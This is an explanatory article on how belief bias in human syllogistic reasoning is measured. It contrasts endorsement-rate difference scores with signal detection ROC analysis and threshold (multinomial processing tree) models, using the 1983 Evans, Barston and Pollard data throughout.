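# Signal detection and accuracy measures in reasoning experiments

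## The belief bias experiment and what it is meant to measure

Psychologists who study deduction give people short arguments and ask whether each conclusion follows from its premises. People often answer wrongly, and some of their mistakes follow patterns. One of the oldest known patterns is belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions regardless of validity. Reports of it go back at least to the 1920s, and psychologists have since proposed half a dozen theories to explain it.

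A person may answer "valid" because she has worked out that the conclusion follows, or because she says "valid" to most arguments or to any argument with a believable conclusion. Counting correct answers therefore measures both how well she tells valid arguments from invalid ones and how ready she is to say "valid". Much of the dispute about belief bias concerns how to measure these separately. Many of the methods for doing so come from signal detection theory, a statistical theory of yes-or-no decisions that began in radar research, where a blip on the screen could come from a real target or from noise alone.

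### Validity and believability

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Whether the conclusion is true in the real world does not matter. Markovits and Nantel (1989), in *The belief-bias effect in the production and evaluation of logical conclusions*, used this syllogism (an argument with two premises and a conclusion): all flowers have petals; roses have petals; therefore, roses are flowers. The argument is invalid because the first premise allows other things to have petals too, so roses could have petals without being flowers. It is still tempting to accept because roses are in fact flowers. Swapping the last two statements makes the argument valid: all flowers have petals; roses are flowers; therefore, roses have petals.

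To see how much of the error came from belief, Markovits and Nantel gave other students the same argument with a nonsense word in place of "roses", so that the conclusion became "pennes are flowers". Each student judged two problems of this invalid form. Those who saw familiar words accepted 1.23 on average, and those who saw nonsense words accepted 0.86. Belief added to the errors, but students accepted more than two in five of these invalid conclusions even when they had no prior belief about them.

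A valid argument can also have a conclusion that most people reject. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then the cheap cigarettes cannot be addictive, so some cigarettes are not addictive.

### The 1983 experiment

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) reported the experiment that most later studies of belief bias copied. They crossed validity with believability, which gives four kinds of argument: valid or invalid, each with a believable or unbelievable conclusion.

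If no A are B and some C are B, it follows that some C are not A, but not that some A are not C. By choosing which category was A and which was C, the experimenters could pair the same conclusion with premises that support it and with premises that do not. The table shows the cigarette version, with "inexpensive" shortened to "cheap", and the percentage of participants who accepted each kind of argument across all topics.

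| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. **92%** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. **46%** |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. **92%** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. **8%** |

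Nearly everyone accepted the invalid argument on the left. In a world where every addictive thing was an expensive cigarette, its premises would still be true but its conclusion would be false.

Twenty-four undergraduates each judged one argument of each kind, every one on a different topic. The premises appeared in a passage of about 80 words, written like a current-affairs article. The experimenters told participants to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. A separate group of 32 people had rated the conclusions for believability.

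Critics had faulted earlier studies of belief bias for leaving other sources of error uncontrolled, and Evans and colleagues chose syllogisms that controlled for two of them. People often read "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A", so the premises were all of kinds that can legitimately be reversed ("no A are B", "some A are B"). People also tend to favour conclusions whose wording echoes that of the premises, so all the conclusions had the same wording pattern.

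The percentages in the table are endorsement rates, meaning the proportion of arguments of each kind that people judged "valid". Participants endorsed 92% of the arguments with believable conclusions and 27% of those with unbelievable ones. Validity had a smaller effect. Participants endorsed 69% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones, and this difference came entirely from arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Statisticians call this uneven effect an interaction between validity and believability, and researchers have spent decades trying to explain it.

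Two further experiments in the same paper tested whether the pattern depended on the set-up. Experiment 2 split 64 people into four groups. One group read the premises without the passage, and another did not have to explain its answers, but the pattern held in all four. In Experiment 3, 32 people got stricter instructions to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion logically followed. They still endorsed 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, though the interaction was weaker and just missed statistical significance (p = .067).

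### From endorsement rates to points on a graph

In signal detection terms, the endorsement rate for valid arguments is the hit rate, and the endorsement rate for invalid arguments is the false-alarm rate. Each level of believability has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. In the first experiment, both rates were .92 for believable conclusions. For unbelievable conclusions, the hit rate was .46 and the false-alarm rate was .08.

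Discriminability is how well a reasoner tells valid from invalid arguments, apart from response bias, which is a general readiness to say "valid" whatever the argument's validity. Trippas (2013), in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, illustrates the difference with a doctor who reads X-rays for tumours. A doctor who finds nearly every tumour may be very good at reading X-rays, or he may just say "tumour" very often, in which case he will also raise many false alarms. His hit rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

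Each pair of rates can be plotted as a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. A person who cannot tell valid from invalid arguments endorses both equally often, so her point is on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Better discriminability moves the point towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low. If a person becomes more willing to say "valid" and her discriminability stays the same, both rates rise and her point moves up and to the right. It moves along the ROC (receiver operating characteristic), the curve of points that share the same discriminability but differ in response bias.

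Here are the 1983 results as ROC points, with the false-alarm rate first. The last row weights each experiment by its number of participants, and its four rates are those Trippas reports.

| | Participants | Believable conclusions | Unbelievable conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 24 | (.92, .92) | (.08, .46) |
| Experiment 2 | 64 | (.66, .86) | (.13, .62) |
| Experiment 3 | 32 | (.67, .91) | (.06, .53) |
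| Combined | 120 | (.71, .89) | (.10, .56) |

In Experiment 1 the believable point sits exactly on the diagonal, as if people ignored logic when the conclusion was believable. This result is the most quoted but also the least secure, because each rate rests on 24 answers. If two fewer people had accepted the invalid argument, its rate would have been .83 and the point would have been above the diagonal. In the two later experiments the believable point lies clearly above the diagonal, so people did distinguish valid from invalid arguments when they liked the conclusion. In the combined figures, though, the hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by only .18 for believable conclusions, compared with .46 for unbelievable ones.

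Most researchers thought that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions, rather than only saying "valid" to them less often. They summarized the evidence with the interaction index, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate for believable conclusions, minus the same difference for unbelievable ones (−.28 in the combined figures). On the graph, their view would mean that the two points lie on different ROCs, with the one for unbelievable conclusions nearer the top left corner.

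But the believable point also lies above and to the right of the unbelievable one, as it would if believable conclusions had simply made people more willing to say "valid". Someone who says "valid" to almost everything will show a small gap between hits and false alarms however well she reasons, because both rates are close to 1. Whether the two points could belong to a single ROC depends on the shape of the curve, which two points are not enough to determine.

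### Why the theories depend on the answer

Evans and colleagues offered three explanations of the interaction in 1983, and only one involved more careful reasoning. In that explanation, which later writers call selective scrutiny, people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. The experimenters doubted it because, if it were true, people who started from the conclusion should have gone on to look at the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the recordings of people thinking aloud, the share who mentioned only the conclusion fell only from 43% to 38%, too small a change to explain the interaction.

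Their other two explanations fared better. One, now called misinterpreted necessity, relies on the fact that the invalid conclusions they used were possible given the premises. On this account, people who do not understand that a conclusion must be necessary, not just possible, decide such cases by belief. Valid arguments do not cause this confusion because their conclusions are necessary. Markovits and Nantel reached a similar view from their own data, where belief had most of its effect on conclusions that the premises left open. The other explanation concerned the materials. People had rated the believable conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so belief may have increased acceptance of the former more than it reduced acceptance of the latter.

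Later theories mostly went back to the idea that an unbelievable conclusion makes people think harder or differently. In mental model theory, people picture a situation in which the premises hold and check whether the conclusion holds too. If it does and they find the conclusion believable, they stop. If they find it unbelievable, they look for another situation in which the premises hold but the conclusion does not. In selective processing theory, people picture only one situation, and they try to find one that confirms a believable conclusion or refutes an unbelievable one. No refuting situation exists for a valid argument, so searching for one helps people reject invalid arguments and seldom leads them to reject valid ones.

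Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, observe that nearly all of these theories, including selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity, predict that people will discriminate valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion is unbelievable. In the earlier thesis, Trippas classed misinterpreted necessity as a response bias that applies only to invalid arguments. Under the definition used here, response bias applies whether or not an argument is valid, so a bias confined to invalid arguments shows up as a difference in discriminability, even though people are not reasoning any harder. A measured difference in discriminability is therefore weaker evidence of extra thinking than it appears.

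The exception is the transitive-chain theory in Guyote and Sternberg's (1978) *A Transitive-Chain Theory of Syllogistic Reasoning*. They proposed that people store each premise as pairs of small pieces of information about how two sets relate, rearrange the pieces into chains, and apply a few rules to the chains. In their account, unbelievable content adds to the load on this process, so people should reason worse about it. Evans and colleagues pointed out that their own interaction was in the opposite direction.

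Researchers also used the interaction to choose among theories that agreed on its direction. Mental model theory implies that the interaction should disappear for syllogisms whose premises fit only one picture, since there is no second picture to find. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992), in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, found that it did disappear, but a later study by Glinsky and Judd found that it did not. If response bias alone can produce the interaction, we can learn little from either result about how people search for counterexamples. The same concern applies to brain imaging. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, argue that researchers who linked right prefrontal activity to resolving conflicts between logic and belief had mistaken a difference in how often people say "valid" for a difference in accuracy.

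Researchers who use the traditional analysis score accuracy and bias as sums and differences of raw endorsement rates, usually with analysis of variance, and interpret the interaction as a difference in reasoning. Their critics estimate discriminability and response bias directly, from an explicit model of the judgement or from a task that rules out response bias. The critics disagree with each other about the result. Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, still concluded that belief affects reasoning, while Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, concluded that belief bias is only a response bias.

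## Difference scores on endorsement rates and why they depend on the baseline

The traditional analysis reduces the four endorsement rates of a belief bias experiment to three numbers. The logic index is the average hit rate minus the average false-alarm rate. The belief index is the average endorsement rate for believable conclusions minus the average for unbelievable ones. The third is the interaction index from the previous section. Here are all three for the 1983 data, with H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate.

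| Index | How to compute it | Experiment 1 | Three experiments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | average H − average F | .69 − .50 = **.19** | .725 − .405 = **.32** |
| Belief | average rate for believable − average rate for unbelievable | .92 − .27 = **.65** | .80 − .33 = **.47** |
| Interaction | (H − F) for believable − (H − F) for unbelievable | .00 − .38 = **−.38** | .18 − .46 = **−.28** |

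Researchers usually use analysis of variance to test whether each index differs from zero. Hardly anyone disputes that people can tell valid from invalid arguments to some extent (the logic index) and accept believable conclusions more often (the belief index). The dispute is about the interaction index, which reveals a difference in reasoning only if H − F measures discriminability and stays the same when people merely become more willing to say "valid". Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2014), in *When more data steer us wrong*, point out that anyone who runs an analysis of variance on endorsement rates makes this assumption, usually without stating it.

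### The straight line behind the analysis

Trippas and colleagues write out the model. Let V be 1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one, and let B be 1 for a believable conclusion and −1 for an unbelievable one. Then:

endorsement rate = m + aV + bB + cVB

Here m is the average endorsement rate, a is half the logic index, b is half the belief index, and c is a quarter of the interaction index. In Experiment 1, m = .595, a = .095, b = .325 and c = −.095. For valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, for example, the formula gives .595 + .095 − .325 + .095 = .46, which is the observed rate.

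If we ignore believability, the hit rate (H) is m + a and the false-alarm rate (F) is m − a, so H = F + 2a. On a graph of hits against false alarms, this is a straight line with a slope of 1. Suppose a group accepts 75% of valid arguments and 25% of invalid ones, which puts it at (.25, .75). If its members become more willing to say "valid" but reason no differently, m rises and a stays the same. Raising m by .15 moves the group to (.40, .90), and H − F is still .50. Using the model therefore means assuming that greater willingness to accept arguments raises both rates by the same number of percentage points.

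Raising m by another .15 gives a false-alarm rate of .55 and an impossible hit rate of 1.05, because the formula does not limit its predictions to values between 0 and 1.

Adding believability to the model does not change this. If the interaction term c is zero, a believable conclusion adds the same amount to both rates, so the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lie on one line of slope 1; otherwise they lie on two different lines. An analysis of variance that detects an interaction therefore detects that the points do not fit a single line of slope 1. This is evidence of a difference in discriminability only if ROCs are lines of slope 1.

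### What the baseline does to the gap

The false-alarm rate (F), or baseline, limits how large H − F can be, because the hit rate (H) cannot go above 1. In Experiment 1, people accepted 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Even if every participant had accepted the valid ones, H − F would have reached only .08, or two people out of 24. For unbelievable conclusions the baseline was 8%, so H − F could have been as large as .92.

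In all three 1983 experiments, the baseline for believable conclusions (the endorsement rate for invalid arguments) was so high that the interaction index would have been negative even if participants had endorsed every valid argument with a believable conclusion. In Experiment 2, this baseline was .66, so the gap between valid and invalid arguments could be at most .34, while the gap for unbelievable conclusions was .49. In Experiment 3, the largest possible gap for believable conclusions was .33, and the gap for unbelievable conclusions was .47.

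Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, describe a similar problem in memory research as a counterfactual question. To compare two people who differ in both hits and false alarms, we need to know how many hits each would have had at the same false-alarm rate. In the combined 1983 data, the hit rate was .56 and the false-alarm rate .10 for unbelievable conclusions, a difference of .46. For believable conclusions, the rates were .89 and .71. Along a line of slope 1, raising the false-alarm rate for unbelievable conclusions to .71 would raise the hit rate to .71 + .46 = 1.17, which is impossible for a rate. The traditional analysis in effect compares the observed .89 with 1.17 and counts the difference as worse reasoning.

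People might accept 71% of invalid arguments because they miss the flaws or because they are generally inclined to accept, and subtracting F from H does not distinguish these explanations. A defender of the traditional analysis can reply that the high baseline is itself the finding, because people who checked believable conclusions carefully would have accepted fewer invalid arguments. That may be true, but it does not show which explanation is correct.

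Dube and colleagues gave two groups the same abstract syllogisms, so belief played no part. Half of the syllogisms were valid, but the researchers told one group that 85% were and the other that 15% were. Rotello and Heit reprint the results in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, next to those of a belief bias experiment that used syllogisms of the same structure.

| Condition | F | H | H − F |
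|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, told that 85% are valid | .67 | .79 | .12 |
| Abstract, told that 15% are valid | .31 | .55 | .24 |
| Believable conclusions | .61 | .86 | .25 |
| Unbelievable conclusions | .32 | .68 | .36 |

If we treat the group that expected mostly valid arguments as the "believable" condition, the interaction index is −.12, compared with −.11 for the real belief manipulation. So a false hint about how many arguments were valid produced as large an interaction as believability did. The hint could have affected more than people's willingness to accept arguments, since those who expect nearly everything to be valid may check less carefully. Still, it would be odd to conclude from these numbers that the hint made one group half as good at logic.

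### Percent correct has the same problem

Many researchers report the percentage of correct answers instead. When half the arguments are valid, the proportion correct is the average of the hit rate and the proportion of invalid arguments that people reject (1 − F), which equals ½ + ½(H − F). Percent correct is therefore H − F on a different scale, and it implies the same straight-line ROCs. In the combined 1983 data, it is 59% for believable conclusions and 73% for unbelievable ones, and the 14-point difference is half the .28 interaction.

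Brady and colleagues note that percent correct is a valid measure in a memory test only if memory is all-or-none, so that a person either remembers an item or guesses. For syllogisms, the equivalent assumption is that a reasoner either sees whether an argument is valid or guesses.

Unequal numbers of valid and invalid items make the problem worse. *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from speed dating, in which men and women judge whether their partners are interested in them. Both groups are equally good at telling, but the men say "yes" more readily. If 15% of partners are interested, the women get 67.5% right and the men 51.4%. If half the partners are interested, both groups get about 59%. Belief bias experiments usually avoid this problem by using as many valid arguments as invalid ones.

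### When accuracy measures acceptance

Another common score compares accuracy on problems where belief and logic agree with accuracy on problems where they conflict. A congruent problem is valid with a believable conclusion or invalid with an unbelievable one. An incongruent problem, often called a conflict problem, is valid but unbelievable or invalid but believable. People get more congruent problems right than incongruent ones, and researchers often treat the difference as a measure of how well people overcome their beliefs.

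Rotello and Heit show in *The neural correlates of belief bias* that it measures something else. Write Hb and Fb for the two rates with believable conclusions, and Hu and Fu for the rates with unbelievable ones. With equal numbers of each kind of problem:

- congruent accuracy = ½(Hb + 1 − Fu)
- incongruent accuracy = ½(Hu + 1 − Fb)
- congruent minus incongruent = ½(Hb + Fb) − ½(Hu + Fu)

The last line is the belief index. In the combined 1983 data, congruent accuracy is .895 and incongruent accuracy is .425, a difference of .47, as in the first table. The index measures how much more often people accept believable conclusions than unbelievable ones. Better or worse discriminability would not change it if the average acceptance rates stayed the same.

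The abstract syllogisms show the same thing, even though participants had no beliefs about the conclusions to overcome. If we label the group that expected mostly valid arguments "believable" and the other group "unbelievable", "congruent" accuracy is .74 and "incongruent" accuracy is .44.

The objection to the brain-imaging studies mentioned earlier rests on the same algebra. Tsujii and Watanabe found that people with more activity in the right inferior frontal cortex during conflict problems had a smaller accuracy gap between conflict and other problems. Tsujii and colleagues later disrupted that region with magnetic stimulation, and the gap grew. Both results may be real, but the accuracy gap in each study is the same measure as the belief index.

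The score is still in use. *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks* (2024), which models how autistic people reason, defines belief bias as lower accuracy on four incongruent syllogisms than on four congruent ones. In *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning*, Wasielewski, Rydzewska and Sedek (2021) gave 115 high school students syllogisms, some about an ordinary garden and some about a genetically transformed one where, for instance, all grapes glow in the dark. Among students with a low working memory span, those with a more depressed mood did much worse, especially on conflict problems. Their larger drop on conflict problems means believability had more effect on which conclusions they accepted. Their lower overall accuracy is separate evidence that they reasoned less well, but it is based on percent correct, which depends on the straight-line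 assumption.

Scoring only conflict problems is riskier still. In *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* (2025), participants judged eight conflict syllogisms and got one point for each correct answer. The study treated higher scores as a sign of more analytical reasoning. It describes conflict syllogisms as invalid but with believable conclusions. If all eight were of that kind, a participant who answered "no" every time would get full marks.

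### Interactions that depend on the scale

A rise in acceptance from 10% to 20% may not reflect the same change in a person's thinking as a rise from 80% to 90%. Suppose people accept arguments more often the stronger the arguments seem to them. As the acceptance rate approaches 100%, it has less room to rise, so equal increases in strength may raise it by fewer and fewer percentage points. Validity could then add the same amount of strength to believable and unbelievable arguments and still produce an interaction between validity and believability in the acceptance rates.

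The 1983 interaction changes direction if we count rejections and compare them as ratios. In the combined data, when conclusions were believable, people rejected 29% of invalid arguments and 11% of valid ones, a fall of 62%. When conclusions were unbelievable, they rejected 90% of invalid arguments and 44% of valid ones, a fall of 51%. By this measure, validity had a slightly larger effect when the conclusion was believable. There is no special reason to prefer either ratios of rejection rates or differences between percentages.

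Statisticians call an interaction removable if it disappears when we stretch or squeeze the scale without changing the order of the values. Whether an interaction is removable depends on where the gaps are. In the combined data, the gap runs from 71% to 89% for believable conclusions and from 10% to 56% for unbelievable ones. The first gap lies entirely above the second, so stretching the top of the scale enough would make them equal. If one gap ran from 30% to 50% and the other from 10% to 80%, the inner one would stay smaller however we stretched the scale. On a graph with one line for each kind of conclusion, those lines would cross. Researchers trust crossover interactions more than others because rescaling can't remove them.

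In Experiment 1, the acceptance rates for believable valid and believable invalid arguments were both 92%. Rescaling cannot make two equal rates differ, so it cannot remove the interaction. The interaction would become removable if one of the 24 participants had rejected the believable invalid argument instead of accepting it. A removable interaction is not always an artefact. The rescaling behind d′, a measure from signal detection theory, does not remove the interaction in the combined 1983 data.

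Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, asked how much evidence for theories of reasoning would survive if researchers stopped assuming a straight-line relation between a mental quantity and the percentages they observe. They re-examined nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited in 2013 as support for two types of thinking, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and reflective. In one of these papers, Evans and Curtis-Holmes had found that time pressure reduced the effect of validity and increased the effect of believability, which they took as a sign that hurried people relied more on intuition.

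Stephens and colleagues used state-trace analysis, plotting the endorsement rate for each kind of argument under time pressure against its rate without time pressure. If a single quantity, such as the strength of the argument, determines both rates, the points should lie on a curve that never turns downwards, whatever its exact shape. The four points from Evans and Curtis-Holmes came very close to such a curve. People accepted the four kinds of argument in nearly the same order with and without time pressure, so the data do not rule out that a single quantity determines both rates.

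The reanalysis of the nine papers included 16 tests, in which a significant result would mean that one quantity was not enough. For three tests, the original papers reported how much participants varied, and none of the three was significant. The other 13 required an assumed standard deviation. Six of them were significant with a value of .10, and none were with .20 or .30. Comparable studies report standard deviations between about .15 and .25, so .10 is optimistically low.

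This weakens the common inference from interactions to two types of thinking, but it does not prove that a single process is enough. The tests used published group averages, and four points can lie close to a rising curve even when two processes are at work. Rotello and colleagues object to difference scores because they think ROCs are curved, so someone who thinks ROCs are straight can reject that objection. Stephens and colleagues assume no particular shape, only that more strength never means less acceptance, and even then most of the interactions are no longer evidence for two types of thinking.

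### Why more data does not help

Testing more people and repeating the experiment, the usual protections against mistakes, do not help when the measure is wrong. In the table above, H − F is .25 for believable conclusions and .36 for unbelievable ones. Rotello and colleagues draw a single curved ROC that passes through both points. If that curve is right, people discriminated equally well in both conditions. But the difference of .11 in H − F is still real, and a larger study will estimate it more precisely. If all the answers were independent, the interaction would be about 1.2 standard errors from zero with 100 answers for each kind of argument, and almost 4 with 1,000. The larger study would therefore make a researcher more certain that reasoning differs, which is false if the curve is right.

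Rotello and colleagues make this argument in a review, relying on simulations that Rotello, Masson and Verde published in 2008. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein have since repeated and extended those simulations in *Stop using d′ and start using da*. They simulated people who take a memory test and say whether they have seen each item before, a task with the same structure as judging validity. Each simulated person took the test in two conditions, with the same memory but a different readiness to say "yes". A sound measure should show a significant difference between the conditions in about 5% of experiments, by chance. The researchers tried 1,476 combinations of settings and simulated 10,000 experiments for each.

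In simulations where memory strength followed bell-shaped distributions, H − F showed a difference far too often. The error rate rose towards 100% as the number of people and items grew, and the largest simulated experiments had only 100 people and 256 items per condition. The simulations assume these distributions, and only data from real reasoners can test that assumption.

Repeating the experiment with the same measure repeats the error, and Rotello and colleagues worry that each successful replication makes researchers less likely to consider other explanations. Their most serious example is police line-ups. Psychologists compared showing a witness all the suspects together with showing them one at a time, and scored accuracy as correct identifications divided by false ones. A meta-analysis of 72 tests with 13,143 participants found a higher ratio for the one-at-a-time method (7.72 against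 5.78), and about a third of US police precincts now use it. But witnesses who see suspects one at a time are less willing to choose anyone, and the ratio tends to rise when people choose less often. Later studies with a total of 5,411 participants compared the methods using ROCs. All found some evidence that the one-at-a-time method was less accurate, and none found that it was more accurate.

### When difference scores do no harm

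Some findings hold on any scale. A point above the diagonal shows that people can tell valid from invalid arguments to some degree. If they accept believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones for both valid and invalid arguments, as in all three 1983 experiments, then belief affects what they accept. The belief index is a reasonable summary of that effect, but it does not measure reasoning skill.

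If one condition has more hits and no more false alarms than the other, we can safely conclude that discriminability differs. As people become more willing to say "valid", their hit rate never falls, so the two conditions cannot lie on the same ROC. Belief bias experiments seldom produce this pattern, because believable conclusions usually raise both rates.

Even if nobody has a response bias, which of two improvements is larger can depend on the measure. Suppose training raises one group from 60% to 70% correct and another from 80% to 90%. The gains are equal in percent correct, but the second is larger in d′.

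H − F is also the right measure if ROCs are straight lines with a slope of 1. Levi and colleagues simulated this case by giving memory strength rectangular distributions, which produce such lines, and the error rate for H − F stayed at about 5%.

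## Threshold models: reasoning that either succeeds or falls back on guessing

In 2000 Klauer and colleagues proposed a model of belief bias whose ROCs are straight but can have slopes other than 1. In their model, a reasoner either works out whether an argument is valid or guesses. Psychologists call this a threshold model because an argument either crosses the threshold for detection or gives the reasoner no information about its validity. The model is a multinomial processing tree, which treats each answer as the end of a branching path with a probability at every branch.

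### The model step by step

Suppose a reasoner reads a valid argument. With probability Dv she detects that it is valid and answers "valid". Otherwise she guesses "valid" with probability g. If the argument is invalid, she detects this with probability Di and answers "invalid". Otherwise she again guesses "valid" with probability g. The guessing rate must be the same in both cases, because when she guesses she does not know which kind of argument she is reading.

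Two paths lead to a hit (detecting, or guessing "valid") and only one leads to a false alarm:

- hit rate: H = Dv + (1 − Dv)g
- false-alarm rate: F = (1 − Di)g

Detection never produces a wrong answer in this model, so every error is a wrong guess. Only g represents response bias. Believability may affect reasoning by changing Dv or Di, and it may affect guessing by changing g.

Take Dv = .4 and Di = .2. If the reasoner guesses "valid" half the time, H = .4 + .6 × .5 = .70 and F = .8 × .5 = .40. If she guesses "valid" only a fifth of the time, H = .52 and F = .16. Solving the second formula for g and putting the result into the first gives the whole ROC:

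H = Dv + F × (1 − Dv)/(1 − Di)

This is a straight line with slope (1 − Dv)/(1 − Di), here .6/.8 = .75. It runs from (0, Dv), where she never guesses "valid", to (1 − Di, 1), where she always does.

The traditional analysis is the special case of the threshold model in which valid and invalid arguments are equally easy to detect. If Dv and Di both equal D, the slope is 1 and H − F = D, so the difference score equals the probability of detection. The threshold model also avoids the impossible predictions of the analysis of variance. For the group at (.25, .75) in the previous section, D is .5, and the line ends at (.50, 1) because the probability of guessing "valid" cannot exceed 1.

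If Dv and Di differ, H − F depends on guessing:

H − F = Dv − (Dv − Di)g

In the example, the gap is .36 when g is .2 and .24 when g is .8. If believable conclusions raised g from .2 to .8 and did nothing else, a researcher would find an interaction index of −.12 and might conclude that people reason worse about believable conclusions. There is no particular reason to expect Dv and Di to be equal. One counterexample is enough to show an argument is invalid, but to be sure it is valid a person has to know that no counterexample exists.

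### What one pair of rates leaves open

The model has three unknowns, but a hit rate and a false-alarm rate are only two numbers, so different parameter values can fit the same data. For example, a hit rate of .70 and a false-alarm rate of .40 fit Dv = .4, Di = .2 and g = .5, but also Dv = .5, Di = 0 and g = .4, or Dv = Di = .3 and g ≈ .57.

Adding a second pair of rates does not solve the problem if believability may change all three quantities. The table shows two explanations that each reproduce, to two decimal places, all four rates in the combined 1983 results: (.71, .89) for believable conclusions and (.10, .56) for unbelievable ones.

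| Explanation | Conclusion | Dv | Di | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief changes only guessing | Believable | .51 | .09 | .78 |
| | Unbelievable | .51 | .09 | .11 |
| Belief changes detection and guessing | Believable | .18 | .18 | .87 |
| | Unbelievable | .46 | .46 | .19 |

The guessing-only explanation is close to the misinterpreted necessity account. People recognise about half of the valid arguments and almost never notice when a conclusion is possible but not necessary. When they fail to detect an argument's status, they guess based on whether they believe its conclusion. In this explanation, the interaction of −.28 comes entirely from guessing. In the other explanation, people detect an argument's status less than half as often when they believe its conclusion, as selective scrutiny and its successors would predict.

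In this model, detection can only raise the hit rate above g and lower the false-alarm rate below it, so g lies between F and H. For unbelievable conclusions, g must be between .10 and .56, and for believable ones between .71 and .89. These ranges do not overlap, so if the model is right, belief must have changed how people guessed. The four rates do not show whether it also changed how well they reasoned.

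When Klauer and colleagues fitted their model to 22 published studies, they also found the data too sparse to tell the competing theories apart, and more studies of the same design would not have helped.

### Changing what people expect

*Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets* (Winiger, Singmann and Kellen, 2018) describes how Klauer and colleagues got round this in their 2000 experiments. They told one group of participants that a sixth of the problems were valid, another that half were, and a third that five sixths were. They assumed that these instructions would change how readily people guessed "valid" but not how well they reasoned. Each group then has its own g, and all three share Dv and Di. This gives six rates and only five unknowns for believable conclusions, and the same for unbelievable ones.

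In the earlier example, two groups with the same detection ability but different expectations might produce the points (.16, .52) and (.40, .70). The slope between them is .18/.24 = .75. Extending the line back to a false-alarm rate of zero gives a hit rate of .40, which is Dv, and the slope then gives Di = 1 − .6/.75 = .2. A third group's point should fall on the same line, which provides a check on the model. Researchers have since disputed whether real reasoning data fit such a line.

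The method assumes that expectations affect only guessing. As with the hint that Dube and colleagues gave, people who expect mostly valid arguments may also check them less carefully. Three points on a line support the assumption but do not rule this out, since points from groups with different detection rates can also line up by chance.

Klauer and colleagues gave each person only eight to twelve problems, probably about as many hard syllogisms as most volunteers will take seriously. With so few per person, they had to pool the answers of everyone in a group, and could not allow for some people reasoning better than others.

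They ran eight experiments, and in the first four they tested the existing theories by translating each into statements about which parameters should be equal. In *Debiasing Reasoning*, Crane (2015) gives the example that if believability makes no difference to how people process valid arguments, Dv should be the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions. A researcher can impose that equality and see whether the model still fits the data.

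Belief affected guessing, as expected, and also detection. No existing theory matched the whole pattern. Validity made a difference even when the conclusion was believable, which counts against selective scrutiny.

### Building one model and choosing which

Klauer and colleagues therefore proposed selective processing theory, in which people build only one mental model and believability determines which one. Evans, Handley and Harper independently proposed a similar theory in *Necessity, possibility and belief* (2001).

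The cigarette syllogisms from the 1983 experiment show how this would work. In the invalid argument with the believable conclusion, no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. A person who believes the conclusion looks for a situation in which the premises and conclusion are all true. She easily finds one, with cheap, non-addictive cigarettes and an expensive, addictive drug, and says "valid". The same search would have succeeded for the valid argument with this conclusion, so it does little to help her tell the two arguments apart.

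To test an argument for the unbelievable conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive, she looks for a situation in which the premises are true but every cigarette is addictive. In the invalid version, the premises are that no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap. Both are true if cigarettes are expensive and addictive and coffee is cheap and addictive, so she rejects the argument. In the valid version, the premises are that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. Those cheap cigarettes cannot be addictive, so she finds no such situation and accepts the argument.

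Klauer and colleagues tested predictions of this theory in the other four experiments and reported that they held. Evidence from outside the multinomial model is more mixed. Ball and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they judged syllogisms, and found that believability and validity affected looking times only after people had seen the conclusion. Crane counts this as strong support for theories in which people start from the conclusion. But people in that study also spent longer on problems with believable conclusions, which Trippas finds hard to reconcile with extra reasoning about unbelievable ones. This result is less of a problem for selective processing than for the older mental model theory, because selective processing requires people to reason differently about unbelievable conclusions, but not necessarily for longer.

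The theory also struggled to explain the minority of people who get nearly everything right. In the original version nobody searches beyond one model, so nobody should perform that well. Stupple and colleagues later added a second route, in which some people resist their first inclination and search exhaustively. Pooling data can hide such differences, since a group's detection rate may average over people who almost always detect whether an argument is valid and people who almost never do.

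### The objection from mental model theory

Klauer and colleagues said they had refuted a number of theories, including the mental model account that Oakhill, Johnson-Laird and Garnham published in 1989. In that account, people look for further models only when a conclusion fits their first model but is unbelievable. Belief can also influence the final answer after the reasoning is done, in a separate step that Oakhill and colleagues called conclusion filtering.

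Garnham and Oakhill defended the account in a comment and the shorter *Postscript* that accompanied it (both 2005). In the comment, they argued that Klauer and colleagues had translated the account wrongly. They said it does not map onto the multinomial model, so a poor fit between the parameters and the supposed predictions is not evidence against it. They also argued that the account could explain the results of all eight experiments, including the four that Klauer and colleagues had offered as support for selective processing.

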